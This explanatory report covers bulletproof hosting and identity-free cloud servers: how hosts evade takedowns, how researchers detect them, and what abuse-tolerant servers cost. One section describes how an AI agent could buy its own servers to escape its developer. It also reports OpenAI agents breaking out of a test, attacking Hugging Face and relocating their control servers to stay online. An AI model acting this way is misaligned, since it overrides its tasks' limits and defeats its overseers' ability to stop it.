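# Bulletproof Hosting and Cloud Computing Without Identity Checks

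## What can put a rented server beyond the reach of the law?

Web hosting is the business of renting out computers that are always connected to the internet. These computers, called servers, hold websites, mail, company databases and the data behind phone apps. Many customers rent a virtual private server (VPS), a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. Criminals also rent servers to host fake bank pages, store stolen data and control hacked computers. When police or a victim trace a crime to a server, they ask the hosting company to switch it off, and the police may also ask who rented it. An ordinary company will usually cooperate. Some companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, refuse and advertise their refusal to criminals. Others are willing to help but can't identify the customer because they never asked for a name. In a few newer markets, software rents out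 the servers, and it is unclear who should receive a complaint.

### The chain behind one server

A VPS that shows visitors a fake bank login page runs on a machine in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and cables to machines with many different owners. The building's operator can unplug the machine or let the police in, and local police can act even if the hosting company is foreign. Dutch police, for example, took a server belonging to the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati at the request of US authorities, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*. But the operator often doesn't know what the machines are doing. In October 2026 Dutch police removed about 50 servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that legal servers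 stood alongside them, which is why the location is not yet public.

The hosting company divides the machine into virtual private servers (VPSs) and can switch off one that hosts a fake bank page while leaving the others running. A reseller may rent capacity from the hosting company in bulk and sell it under another name. In that case, only the reseller deals with the user.

Every server also needs an IP address, the number to which other computers send their traffic. Regional registries (RIPE, in Europe) allocate these addresses in blocks and record who holds them. A host can hold a block directly or lease one from a broker, who can take it back. The host also needs an upstream provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, usually from one autonomous system (AS) to another. An AS is a network under one operator's control, identified by a number (ASN). If a host's only upstream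 provider cuts the connection, all of the host's customers go offline at once.

The last two parties don't handle the server itself. One is the domain registrar, which sells the name that visitors type. If the name stops working, the server keeps running, so the effect of a domain seizure is hard to judge. On 27 October 2026, US officials announced that they had seized virtualine.net, the main domain of a Russian-speaking bulletproof host called Virtualine. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, quotes the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, which pointed out that a seizure disrupts how customers find a service but does not establish that the operator has stopped work. The other party handles the rent payments. A card company can close a host's account, but cryptocurrency payments don't require a card company.

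At least seven parties could in principle act against the fake bank page, but those far from the user have only imprecise ways to do it. The main official guidance, *Bulletproof Defense* (2025) by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, warns that blocking a whole AS may cut off legitimate traffic, because criminals often occupy only a small part of it. The parties close to the user can act more precisely, but each can point to somebody else. In *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, an analysis for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, Arnold (2025) describes how investigators are sent from one party to the next. The data centre refers them to the customer who installed the machine, and that customer refers them to the machine's owner. The owner only rents out virtual machines and has nothing on the user but an email address and a cryptocurrency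 wallet. The upstream provider objects that it only moves packets and that policing them would be censorship.

Court orders have the same problem. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), criminals' servers are sometimes rented through several layers of sub-leases in different countries, and investigators often get evidence late or incomplete because the companies keep little data or redirect the request to an intermediary.

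Much of this system depends on abuse complaints, which notify a provider that one of its customers is doing harm from a given address. Hosts rely heavily on these notices. In *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting companies respond to warnings about security holes, most companies monitored their systems to keep the service running, and only a minority actively assessed the security of what their customers had installed. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) likewise describes hosts as typically learning of abuse only when somebody notifies them, with reactions that range from vigilant through slow and negligent to bulletproof. A criminal server on a company's network is therefore weak evidence against the company, and how the company responds to a complaint is much better evidence.

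The other routine safeguard is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business establishes who a customer is before serving them. CISA and its partners suggest that internet providers collect personal data, authenticated proof of identity, company details and bank details, which the provider might confirm with a one-cent payment. This advice is not binding.

### Which aim of enforcement fails

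People who go after a criminal server may want to stop the activity, identify the person behind it, or prevent that person from renting another server the next day. They can easily achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a host may delete a fake bank page within an hour without anyone learning who put it up.

A bulletproof host first frustrates efforts to stop the activity. CISA and its partners define such a host as an internet infrastructure provider that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases their infrastructure to ...". They add that these providers do not engage in good faith with legal processes, such as subpoenas and court orders, or with complaints from victims and third parties. This conduct sets them apart from other hosts. Their services are as open to disruption as anyone else's, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *"Bulletproof" hosting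 providers* (2025), which therefore calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing".

A definition that depends on what the host knows is hard for outsiders to apply. Spamhaus uses a looser definition that also covers hosts that tacitly decline to disconnect criminals. The internet-scanning company Censys notes in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a bulletproof network and an ordinary VPS company with some abusive customers can look alike in a scan. Censys instead relies on a documented history of ignored complaints to tell them apart.

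Virtualine is an especially clear case. The US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) cites a forum post of September 2024 that invited customers to use the service for "all illegal/black hat activities", except child content and terrorism. From January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, and a victim's lawyer sent Virtualine notices about sexual images of minors on one customer's server. Virtualine kept the customer and helped it build a second site, which was still online when the department announced the seizure.

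Identifying the customers of a bulletproof host is also difficult. Arnold warns that investigators cannot trust data from such a company, and that some companies in the chain have passed police requests on to the people under investigation. But a host that ignores the police may still keep records that they can later seize. The Dutch police said the Limburg case had given them information on more than 3,000 customers.

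A KYC-free cloud, meaning servers or computing rented without verified identity, presents nearly the opposite situation. The provider may obey the law in every respect. When it receives a complaint about a fraudulent page, it agrees and switches off the VPS. If the police then bring a court order, it hands over everything it has, which may be an email address and a payment record. The shutdown stops the activity, but the records don't identify the customer. The provider therefore can't reliably recognise the same person behind a new account and keep them out.

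In permissionless markets, including some for the chips that run AI, software matches renters with machine owners and passes on the payment, and no central operator has to approve a renter. The renter needs only a cryptocurrency wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that could support themselves financially, points out that controlling a wallet requires a cryptographic key, not an account tied to a verified person. Each machine still has an owner, who can stop the activity on it by unplugging it. Efforts to prevent a new rental fail most completely, because no company in the middle can turn the renter away and the software can match them with another owner's machine.

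Real cases mix these conditions. The machine owner in Arnold's run-around, with only an email address and a wallet on file, could be a careless business or a bulletproof host posing as one. Distinguishing the conditions is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, identity checks will not deter a host that already knows its customers are criminals, and punishing bad faith will not help when a host cooperates but has nothing to hand over.

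### Why the server has to stay up

Only some crimes need a durable server. According to the security company Trend Micro, a short-lived server is enough for jobs such as scanning networks or sending phishing mail, but back-end systems need solid bulletproof hosting hidden behind intermediary machines. A sender of phishing mail who loses a server can start again on another, whereas a criminal who has infected ten thousand computers may lose them all if the command-and-control server they contact for instructions vanishes and no replacement has been arranged. A ransomware gang needs to keep one site online for negotiating with victims and another for publishing stolen files, and a drug market earns nothing while it is shut.

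Virtualine's income is consistent with this. According to TRM Labs figures reported by Kapko, nearly 44% of the direct payments that Virtualine received from customers and other identified parties in 2026 came from a Russian drug marketplace, nearly 17% from a sextortion scheme, almost 13% from a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments and nearly 5% from ransomware. The figures cover only payers whom TRM could identify, so the true mix may differ. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that very few cybercriminals have the skills to manage secure infrastructure, and that one bulletproof host can serve hundreds of them.

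To keep running against its developer's wishes, an AI system would need servers that the developer does not control. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until a computer runs it, and whoever controls that computer can stop it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication roughly as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools) putting a complete working copy of itself, including the weights, on other machines without human supervision. The agent could break into those machines or pay for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* sketches how an agent could earn money and spend it on cloud services that accept cryptocurrency. The software agents in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) buy their own VPSs, though so far only on replicas of the Bitcoin network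 and a VPS marketplace.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that over a weekend the agents moved the infrastructure coordinating the attack between online services to keep it running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) places these control servers on "public services". Because the agents kept moving, they did not need a host that ignores complaints. That worked for a few days and for control software, which is usually small. It is less clear that it would work for the models themselves, which need far more computing power than an ordinary VPS provides.

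### From the Russian Business Network to the present

Bulletproof hosting first drew wide attention in the mid-2000s with the Russian Business Network, a company in St Petersburg. It guaranteed that the websites it hosted would stay up even if they contained illegal content, malware or phishing pages. According to Virus Bulletin's *Bulletproof hosting firm claims legitimacy* (2007), a representative insisted that the business was entirely legal and hinted at suing its critics. The Washington Post (2007) reported that weeks later several of its main upstream providers cut it off and it gave up most of its IP addresses. Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) found many of the operations it had hosted coming out of China, with similar content also reported in Turkey and Taiwan.

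Pressure on upstream providers worked against American hosts too. The journalists' association IRE (2008) credits Brian Krebs's reporting with leading Atrivo's providers to disconnect it. In November 2008 two upstream companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host whose customers were sending a large part of the world's spam. A disconnected host can look for new providers, but changing them often can make it easier to detect. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021), a study of a bulletproof host that police had taken down, mentions frequent changes of upstream provider as one of the signs researchers use to identify such companies.

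Older bulletproof hosts often owned everything from the building to the virtual machines. Arnold calls them monolithic and considers them in decline, at least where the police are active, because a building is slow and expensive to move. Most of the bulletproof hosts that Spamhaus now tracks assemble their service from parts that belong to different companies, some of them shell companies. Europol reports that some criminal groups are instead buying their own hardware, so that no hosting company can receive a legal order. The two trends can coexist because a group that serves only itself has no customers to keep online while it moves.

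Governments have become much more active against bulletproof hosts since mid-2025. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) lists US sanctions on the Aeza Group in July 2025 and joint US, British and Australian sanctions that November on Media Land, the company of a veteran operator known as yalishanda. In late April 2026, yalishanda's service for rapidly rotating addresses faltered and the operator dropped out of sight; a Russian court record shows a house arrest in a payment fraud case. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, had been following 2,240 customer domains on that service. By June, about two months after the operator disappeared, 1,439 of them were still active, and 1,156 of those, about half of the original total, still ran on infrastructure that Intel 471 had already linked to yalishanda.

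## How does a bulletproof host keep its customers online?

Yalishanda's service ran on machines rented from other companies. Before the operator disappeared, the customer domains that Intel 471 was tracking pointed to 179 IP addresses at 19 hosting companies, some of which rented out only a single machine. None of these companies could have ended the service by shutting off the machines it rented out. Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks instead, and many stopped doing so only after outsiders learned to recognise such networks and cut them off.

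### A network of its own

In this oldest design, the host has its own AS, so complaints about its customers come to the host itself, which can ignore or obstruct them. CISA and its partners mention hosts that demand onerous paperwork before they will consider a takedown, and hosts that answer complaints from temporary email accounts. Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin, in *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, describe another method, in which the host warns the customer, moves the customer's server to addresses in another country, and assures the person who complained that it has dealt with the matter.

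Kropotov and colleagues at Trend Micro know of no criminal host that accepts every kind of crime. Each refuses some because it has to keep its upstream providers and the local police reasonably content. New hosts that openly broke the law of the country where their servers were located usually lost the servers eventually.

The weakness of the design is that ignored complaints leave a visible trail. On an ordinary network a phishing page tends to vanish within days, while on a network that protects criminals such pages stay up and accumulate. In 2009 Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues, in *FIRE*, turned this difference into a reputation score for networks. Their system collected the addresses of three kinds of server: those that control hacked computers, those that install malware on visitors' machines, and those that host phishing pages. It then checked regularly whether each server was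 still online. It ignored phishing servers that disappeared in under three days and control servers that disappeared in under four, since most of these were hacked machines that an honest company had cleaned up. The score for a network was

M = 2^(−s/4) × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of malicious addresses of the three kinds and s is the size of the network in blocks of 4,096 addresses. The first factor corrects for size. It halves the count for a network of four blocks and divides it by sixteen for a network of sixteen blocks. Without it, the largest internet providers would top the list simply because they have the most hacked customers.

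On 1 June 2009 the system scored 417 ASes, and the researchers found outside evidence of malicious activity in all of the top ten. They had no list of known criminal networks, so they could not measure how many the system had missed or wrongly flagged. The top ten also included LeaseWeb and OVH, two large companies with many ordinary customers, so a bad score could evidently come from either a criminal company or an honest one with criminal customers.

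Being singled out could shut down a host that really was criminal. By mid-2009 the Triple Fiber Network had lost its upstream providers after bad publicity, as Atrivo and McColo had before it. Stone-Gross and colleagues expected the customers to resume elsewhere, but only after some time rebuilding. Other networks could also refuse all traffic from such a host, and Spamhaus published a list for that purpose.

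A bulletproof host can keep its customers online by changing its network's identity. According to CISA and its partners, internet registries issue a new ASN two to five business days after a host applies. The host then moves its addresses to the new number, and filters that block the old one stop working. Some hosts also use shell companies. Kropotov and colleagues give the example of a network registered in the Seychelles whose owners transfer its addresses to a new company once complaints reach a critical number, then close the old company. To the people who complained, the offending network appears to have been shut down, although the same group controls both companies.

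Bulletproof hosts still move to new networks. In February and March 2025, the security company Intrinsec's decoy computers recorded more and more attacks from small autonomous systems (ASes) that each held only a few address blocks. Intrinsec's *BtHoster* (2025) traced several of these ASes to a single bulletproof host, btHoster, which had created them to escape its bad reputation. Another host, Stark Industries, moved its addresses to new networks around the time the European Union sanctioned it in 2025.

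Such moves are visible because networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach and by what route. Konte, Perdisci and Feamster (2015), in *ASwatch*, built a detector that uses only these announcements. It searches for routes that exist only briefly and for networks that keep changing their connections. A reputation score can flag a network only after its customers have attacked somebody, whereas routing behaviour may reveal it earlier. ASwatch detected up to 93% of known malicious ASes and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones. Over nearly three years it found about 72% of the malicious ASes that were observable, against about 34% for BGP Ranking, a reputation score based on blocklists. CIRCL, the Luxembourg centre that runs BGP Ranking, reported this second comparison in *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015).

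These percentages rest on little evidence. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues note in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* that ASwatch relied on 15 ASes labelled as bulletproof. With so few, detecting one more or one fewer would change the detection rate by almost seven percentage points. Internet registries also hand out thousands of new ASNs a year, and a 5% error rate means 50 false alarms for every thousand honest networks. That is acceptable for deciding which networks to investigate, but much too high for automatic blocking.

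### Resellers inside ordinary networks

By the time ASwatch appeared, many bulletproof hosts no longer needed their own AS. In 2017, Alrwais and colleagues described hosts that had become resellers, mostly for cheaper hosting companies. The company supplying such a reseller is often not complicit and has many honest customers, so outsiders hesitate to block it. Many of the cheaper companies also left their resellers to answer complaints, so the bulletproof host once again received the complaints about its own customers.

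Becoming a reseller was easy. The researchers applied to two hosting companies' reseller programmes under an invented identity and had working servers within days.

To measure how common the arrangement was, the researchers took 30,000 addresses that a commercial blocklist had flagged over three days in July 2016. Only 50 of them belonged to ASes whose scores were bad enough to count as bulletproof. About 80% of the 30,000 were in sub-allocations, smaller blocks that a network carves out of its own address space, and the network's customers managed 43% of those. Many of these customers were surely not bulletproof hosts, since an honest business's hacked website ends up on the same blocklist. Even so, a defender who looked only for criminal ASes would have missed nearly all of the flagged addresses.

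A reseller can be evicted, which is why Alrwais and colleagues say that this kind of hosting is not truly bulletproof. Eventually the company above it acts, or blocklists make its addresses useless, and its customers have to move. But resellers are good at moving them. Three times, blocklists caught addresses that the researchers were renting from a bulletproof host, and each time the host moved them to another address block. The researchers also found 1.6 million domain names that had moved between blocks their system classified as malicious. On average, these names had used three such blocks and survived for 6.7 months.

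A host can also get fresh IP addresses without renting machines. Registries have almost run out of the older type of address (IPv4), and companies with spare blocks lease them out, often through brokers. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* (Degen, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains why leasing suits a bulletproof host. A lease can be as short as one month, the registry isn't involved, and the block stays registered to the company leasing it out. The host can use a clean block until it appears on blocklists, then return it and lease another.

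Leasing is still a small part of the internet, but it is growing. Du, Fontugne and colleagues (2024), in *Sublet Your Subnet*, estimated that 4.1% of all advertised IPv4 blocks, or 0.9% of the address space in use, were on lease in April 2024. Li, Xu and Chung, in *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era*, counted about 35,000 leased blocks at the start of a four-year period and 45,000 at the end. Du and colleagues also found that leased space was five times as likely to be abused as other space, and Degen and colleagues found leased blocks 2.89 times as likely to appear on blocklists in February 2025. The two studies may have measured abuse differently, so the lower figure is not good evidence of an improvement. Bulletproof hosts may not be the only cause of the abuse, since commercial VPN services also lease addresses and end up on blocklists. On the strictest list that Degen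 and colleagues used, less than 1% of blocks appeared, whether leased or not.

### Markets for other people's servers

In the third design, the host acts as a marketplace and owns neither servers nor data centres. Kropotov and colleagues report that many bulletproof hosts work this way. They know which legitimate companies will tolerate which activities, match customers to those companies, and help settle complaints. MaxiDed, whose records Dutch police seized in 2018, even relied on outside merchants to buy the servers. When a hosting company discovers what a server is for, the merchant loses an account, but the marketplace can offer the customer a server from another merchant.

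This protects the marketplace from hosting companies but much less from the police, because the marketplace has to be easy to find and its customers, merchants and payments all meet in one place. The servers are also at risk. In forum discussions that Kropotov and colleagues read, criminals blamed the failure of some hosts on the seizure of servers they had sublet. The same researchers warn that a host with short-term leases can't keep its customers' data secret, because somebody else holds the machines. They consider a host with its own hardware more suitable for critical systems, which may be why the oldest design has survived alongside the newer ones despite its exposure.

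### Fast flux and the large clouds

Each of the three designs can be combined with fast flux, the technique that yalishanda sold. Before a browser opens a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns an IP address. In a fast-flux service, the operator keeps changing which address DNS returns. Each address belongs to a cheap front machine that holds nothing of value and forwards traffic to a hidden server. If a hosting company switches off one front machine, the operator takes its address out of rotation and the next visitor arrives through another. Investigators looking for the hidden server must first get information from the front machine, which may already be gone.

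The constant changes are a warning sign, but content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of websites on many machines so that pages load faster, also give changing answers. CISA and its partners therefore advise defenders to list the CDNs they expect to see before blocking anything that looks like fast flux. The domain name stays the same, so a registrar can defeat fast flux for a site by suspending its name. Criminals respond by using many names. Alrwais and colleagues counted 260 million on the blocks they considered malicious, and nearly 88% of the names lasted about a day.

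Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, combined several of these methods with IP addresses from major cloud companies. The security company Silent Push says in *Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL for Enabling Global Cybercrime* that it exposed Funnull in October 2024. The US government sanctioned Funnull in May 2025. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought the addresses in bulk and sold them to criminals. Many of these criminals ran fake investment sites, where victims drawn in through online friendships or romances lost the cryptocurrency they put in. Funnull also supplied the web designs and used software to generate many similar domain names. When a cloud company tried to take a site down, the criminals could quickly switch to another name and address.

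A site of this kind can stay online if its host replaces whatever is taken down, even if the host doesn't resist takedowns. The Treasury links Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. Victims in the United States reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each, and the Treasury thinks the real total is higher because many people never report the crime. The cloud companies were in the same position as the cheaper hosting companies that Alrwais and colleagues had studied. They had rented to an intermediary, and their reputation protected its customers from being blocked.

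More recent measurements also find criminals on the networks of large companies. After yalishanda's service faltered in April 2026, 84 of the domains that left moved to Cloudflare, more than to any other provider. Intel 471 stresses that this does not show Cloudflare knowingly helped. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), which covers more than a million domains used in attacks, finds large numbers of them on a few shared addresses. It notes that Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud accept abuse reports, but argues that the scale of the misuse makes it necessary for them to arrange automated takedowns with the people who track the attacks.

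### Looking for bad blocks inside good networks

A score for a whole network is too coarse if criminals occupy only part of it. A blocklist of single addresses is too narrow, since the host can move a customer to a neighboring address. Alrwais and colleagues tried to work at an intermediate scale by finding the particular blocks of addresses that a bulletproof reseller had rented.

Between December 2015 and August 2016, the researchers collected 25 snapshots of Whois, the public registration records of the five regional registries, covering the whole IPv4 address space. They looked for sub-allocations, which are address blocks inside larger registered blocks, and kept those that hosted more than ten domains and used over a quarter of their addresses. For these blocks they obtained about 1.5 terabytes of passive DNS data, a historical record of which names pointed to which addresses.

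They calculated 14 features for each block from this material. Eleven came from DNS, two from Whois (the block's size and age), and one was the reputation of the surrounding AS. The DNS features reflect how a bulletproof host does business. Its customers come and go quickly, so the names on the block change often. It rotates addresses to escape blocklists, so no address stays in use for long. It has paid for the whole block and wants to fill it, so few addresses are unused. The researchers preferred such features because a host could disguise them only by hurting its own business, for example by leaving addresses unused or accepting fewer abusive customers.

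They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two groups apart, on 891 blocks that Spamhaus had linked to criminals and 818 blocks belonging to leading hosting companies. In the main test, they repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest. It found 98% of the malicious blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were clean.

The classifier did much worse on harder examples. The researchers had bought services from bulletproof hosts and traced the addresses they received to 21 sub-allocations, of which the classifier flagged only a third. It may have been right not to flag some of the others, because a block can contain one bulletproof customer and many innocent ones (one of the 21 belonged to Amazon). It flagged 55% of the blocks that Spamhaus had once listed but since archived. It also flagged 48 of 112 blocks that the researchers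 had labelled as clean. All 48 belonged to one cloud company, which had held them since 1997 and had probably hosted some abuse unintentionally in that time.

The low error rate in the main test is also hard to apply to the whole internet, because about half of the blocks in that test were malicious, a far higher share than in real life. When the researchers ran the classifier on every suitable block, it examined about 192,000 per snapshot and flagged around 20,000. It had wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean blocks in the test, and at that rate about 2,800 of the 20,000, or one in seven, would be clean. The researchers checked 20 flagged blocks by hand and found one mistake, which is encouraging, but 20 is too few to rule out an error rate of one in seven. Over the whole period the classifier flagged 39,000 different blocks in 3,200 ASes, and 50 ASes accounted for more than half of them.

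The classifier was also slow, because it needs to see some activity before it can judge a block. It flagged 44% of the 39,000 blocks in the first snapshot, and the others after an average of 130 days. Blocks that data centres withdrew from a customer had existed for only 121 days on average, so a host that moves often enough will usually be gone before the classifier flags it.

The method assumes that hosting companies honestly register the address blocks they pass on to resellers. If a company registers nothing, the reseller's addresses appear only as part of the company's own much larger block, and there is no separate unit to score. Alrwais and colleagues found that many of the abused companies kept their records up to date. They suggested that a company that stopped might be complicit, and that this could justify action against its entire network. A company can also defeat the method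 while registering everything. One American hosting group kept passing blocks back and forth among its subsidiaries and resellers, and the classifier flagged only 44 of its roughly 7,000 sub-allocations. The researchers could not tell whether the group meant to avoid detection.

The growth of leasing has weakened the assumption because, as Degen and colleagues point out, the company using a leased block may not appear in Whois at all. In *Discussion*, a message to a RIPE working group about the transparency of IPv4 leasing, a researcher reports on a sample of 50 leased blocks. Only 26% had a contact for abuse complaints, and more than half did not identify the company using the addresses. The sample is small, but the researcher attributes the gaps to a lack of clear common guidelines on how to record a lease. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence of complicity, and punishing whole networks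 for it would harm many honest lessors. A missing name does less harm to the classifier than a missing block, since none of the 14 features depends on who the customer is. But it makes it harder to follow a reseller from one company to the next, which Alrwais and colleagues did by matching names and email addresses.

### What a filter can safely block

CISA and its partners warn that a company under attack from a bulletproof host may cut off legitimate traffic if it blocks all traffic from the AS involved.

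*Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) calculates the damage a government would do by blocking entire ASes to stop Snowflake, a tool that helps people get around internet censorship by routing their traffic through volunteers' computers. Hosting companies' networks contained fewer than 15% of these computers, but blocking them caused over 80% of the damage to popular websites. Blocking one Amazon network raised the share of the world's top 100 domains lost from 1.37% to 5.48%, and later adding Cloudflare's network raised it from 8.22% to 17.81%. A defender who blocked either network because of a Funnull customer would do similar harm to its own users.

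The data used to identify bad networks can also mislead. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, a study made for the Dutch police, notes that one hosting company may have several ASes and one AS may carry the customers of several companies. Services such as Cloudflare can also hide which company hosts a site. The study combined eight sources of abuse reports from 2014 and found that 93% of the pairs of domain and address appeared in only one source, so a company's reputation can depend heavily on which lists someone consults. The study recommends measuring how long abuse lasts separately from how often it occurs, because duration better reflects how the company behaves.

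CISA and its partners recommend that defenders keep a list of addresses, address ranges and ASNs that they have strong reason to consider malicious, rather than block whole networks by default. Defenders should build the list from several sources, compare it with their network's normal traffic, and review it automatically and often, so that an address comes off the list when an honest customer takes it over. For each entry, they should weigh the harm to legitimate traffic when deciding whether to block a single address, a range or the entire AS. They should also record when and why they made each decision, and give people blocked by mistake a quick way to ask for a correction. Intel 471 also advises against blocking a hosting company merely because criminals have used it, and recommends tracking groups of related domains, certificates and servers instead.

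The guidance also suggests that internet providers tell customers what they filter and let them opt out, or offer stricter filters that customers can switch on themselves. It proposes an industry-wide code of conduct, which providers could write into the contracts under which they exchange traffic. Under such a code, they might block all the malicious ranges of an AS for a set time, such as 90 days, and then ask its operator or upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers are gone. If nothing has changed, they would block the ranges again.

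Blocking address ranges still works after a host changes its ASN, the most obvious way to evade a block, but it works less well when the host leases its addresses. A host on a one-month lease can give up the range long before the block's 90 days are over, and the next company to lease it may be blocked for something it did not do. Degen and colleagues found that brokers already sell help with getting addresses removed from blocklists. An honest new lessee needs that service, but a lessor can also use it to clean up a range after one bulletproof host and lease it to the next.

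## What does bulletproof hosting cost, and how often is the server lost?

The best evidence on what bulletproof servers cost and how long they last comes from MaxiDed, the marketplace whose records Dutch police seized in 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) used those records to reconstruct more than seven years of its business. It found that servers on which customers could openly break the rules cost only about 50% more than ordinary ones, and that most of them ran until the end of the lease. Bulletproof hosts also advertise their prices on criminal forums, but an advert doesn't show whether anyone paid the price or how long the server lasted.

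### How the researchers got the records

MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, a Caribbean island state, and sold its services openly on the web. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police seized its servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. The Dutch investigators got the company's internal sales system running again and let the researchers study its database and source code. Two of the researchers worked in the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit. The database covered January 2011 to May 2018 and contained the servers on offer, the orders, the payments MaxiDed made and received, and the dates each server started and stopped.

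Criminals may keep false records, so the researchers checked MaxiDed's against outside evidence. The police had tapped MaxiDed's main server for more than two years before the raid, and the intercepted data agreed with the seized data. Every package in the Internet Archive's old copies of MaxiDed's shop also appeared in the database. For a sample of over 50 packages, the researchers configured the same server on the supplier's website, and the price matched the cost MaxiDed had recorded.

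The check on payments was weaker. The payment company WebMoney had given the police ten days of transactions from one account, and these matched only 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments in MaxiDed's books for that period. The other 14 may have gone through other accounts. The database also had errors and gaps. For example, 2.9% of server orders referred to packages missing from the catalogue, and payment records were missing for 135 days in early 2011. Most of these problems date from 2011 and 2012, so the figures for later years are more reliable.

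### How MaxiDed passed on the risk

MaxiDed owned neither a network nor IP addresses. It relied on 14 outside merchants, unknown to its customers, who offered servers from ordinary hosting companies under MaxiDed's name. Some merchants had reseller accounts, but many copied offers from the hosting companies' public auction pages. The merchant rented a server only after the customer had paid MaxiDed, which kept 20% of the price.

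Under this arrangement, the customer bore the cost of a shutdown. If a hosting company ended a lease early, the merchant already had the money and MaxiDed gave no refund. MaxiDed also mostly avoided dealing with the hosting companies directly, since it supplied only 29 of the 14,931 packages that allowed abuse and left the rest to the merchants. The merchants didn't have to find customers or collect money from them.

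After a shutdown, MaxiDed could charge the customer again. In one exchange, it demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to restore a suspended server, and the customer complained about the price. In another, staff had given a customer a new address after the old one stopped receiving traffic. The customer then admitted to having run attack software and a control server for hacked computers on the machine, and asked for a fresh installation, which staff completed within minutes.

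Noroozian and colleagues consider "bulletproof" a misleading word for a business like MaxiDed and suggest "agile abuse enabler" instead. MaxiDed permitted abuse and replaced lost servers quickly, but customers mostly had to keep their own services running.

Over the years the merchants used 394 hosting companies. Moldova had the most abuse-allowing servers, but Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands also had many. Fifteen companies hosted half of the abuse-allowing servers that MaxiDed sold. Pressure on those companies might have achieved little, because the merchants could have moved to any of several hundred others. Removing the two merchants who supplied 89% of the abuse-allowing packages would have done more damage, but investigators could hardly have identified them without MaxiDed's own records.

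The usual detection methods also missed most of this activity. The classifier that Alrwais and colleagues built depends on Whois entries for the address blocks that resellers rent. Noroozian and colleagues looked up ten servers at each of 22 reputable hosting companies and found such an entry for only 24% of the servers, and none of the entries named MaxiDed. In 2016, domain names pointed to 985 addresses used by MaxiDed's customers, and the most thorough of the four blocklists available for that year flagged 85 of them.

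### What customers paid for permission

Merchants marked each package with the kinds of abuse it allowed. The median dedicated server (a whole physical machine) cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it did not. For a VPS, the medians were $35 and $25. The markup was 54% for a dedicated server and 40% for a VPS, much less than earlier anecdotes had suggested. These are catalogue prices, and the two kinds of package may have differed in hardware, so the markup for allowing abuse could itself be somewhat higher or lower.

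Competition probably kept prices down. Only 3,066 of the 14,931 packages that allowed abuse ever sold, about a fifth, and three of the 14 merchants earned nothing. Demand was also modest. In more than seven years, 6,782 people bought a server from MaxiDed, and about two thirds of them bought at least one that allowed abuse.

Prices varied more with the kind of abuse. Noroozian and colleagues sorted the packages into five risk groups by the most troublesome activity each allowed. The riskiest was spoofing, or sending traffic under a false source address, usually to make other computers flood a victim with replies. In the table below, prices, leases and days lost are medians. The last column, calculated from the three before it, is the share of the rent a customer could expect to lose.

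| Riskiest activity allowed | Price per month | Lease | Servers ended early | Paid days lost | Expected share of rent lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 | 1.7% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 | 4.6% |
| Double VPNs, seedboxes (servers for sharing files) | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 | 7.2% |
| Gambling, link spam, ignored copyright complaints, counterfeit medicines | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 | 4.2% |
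| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 | 1.0% |
| Spoofing | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 | 3.7% |

### What a shutdown cost the customer

Suppose a customer rents a server that allows spoofing for 31 days at $174 a month. The rent comes to about $5.60 a day. Hosting companies shut down 19% of these servers early, and the customers affected lost a median of six days that they had already paid for. The expected loss per lease is therefore

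0.19 × 6 days × $5.60 per day ≈ $6

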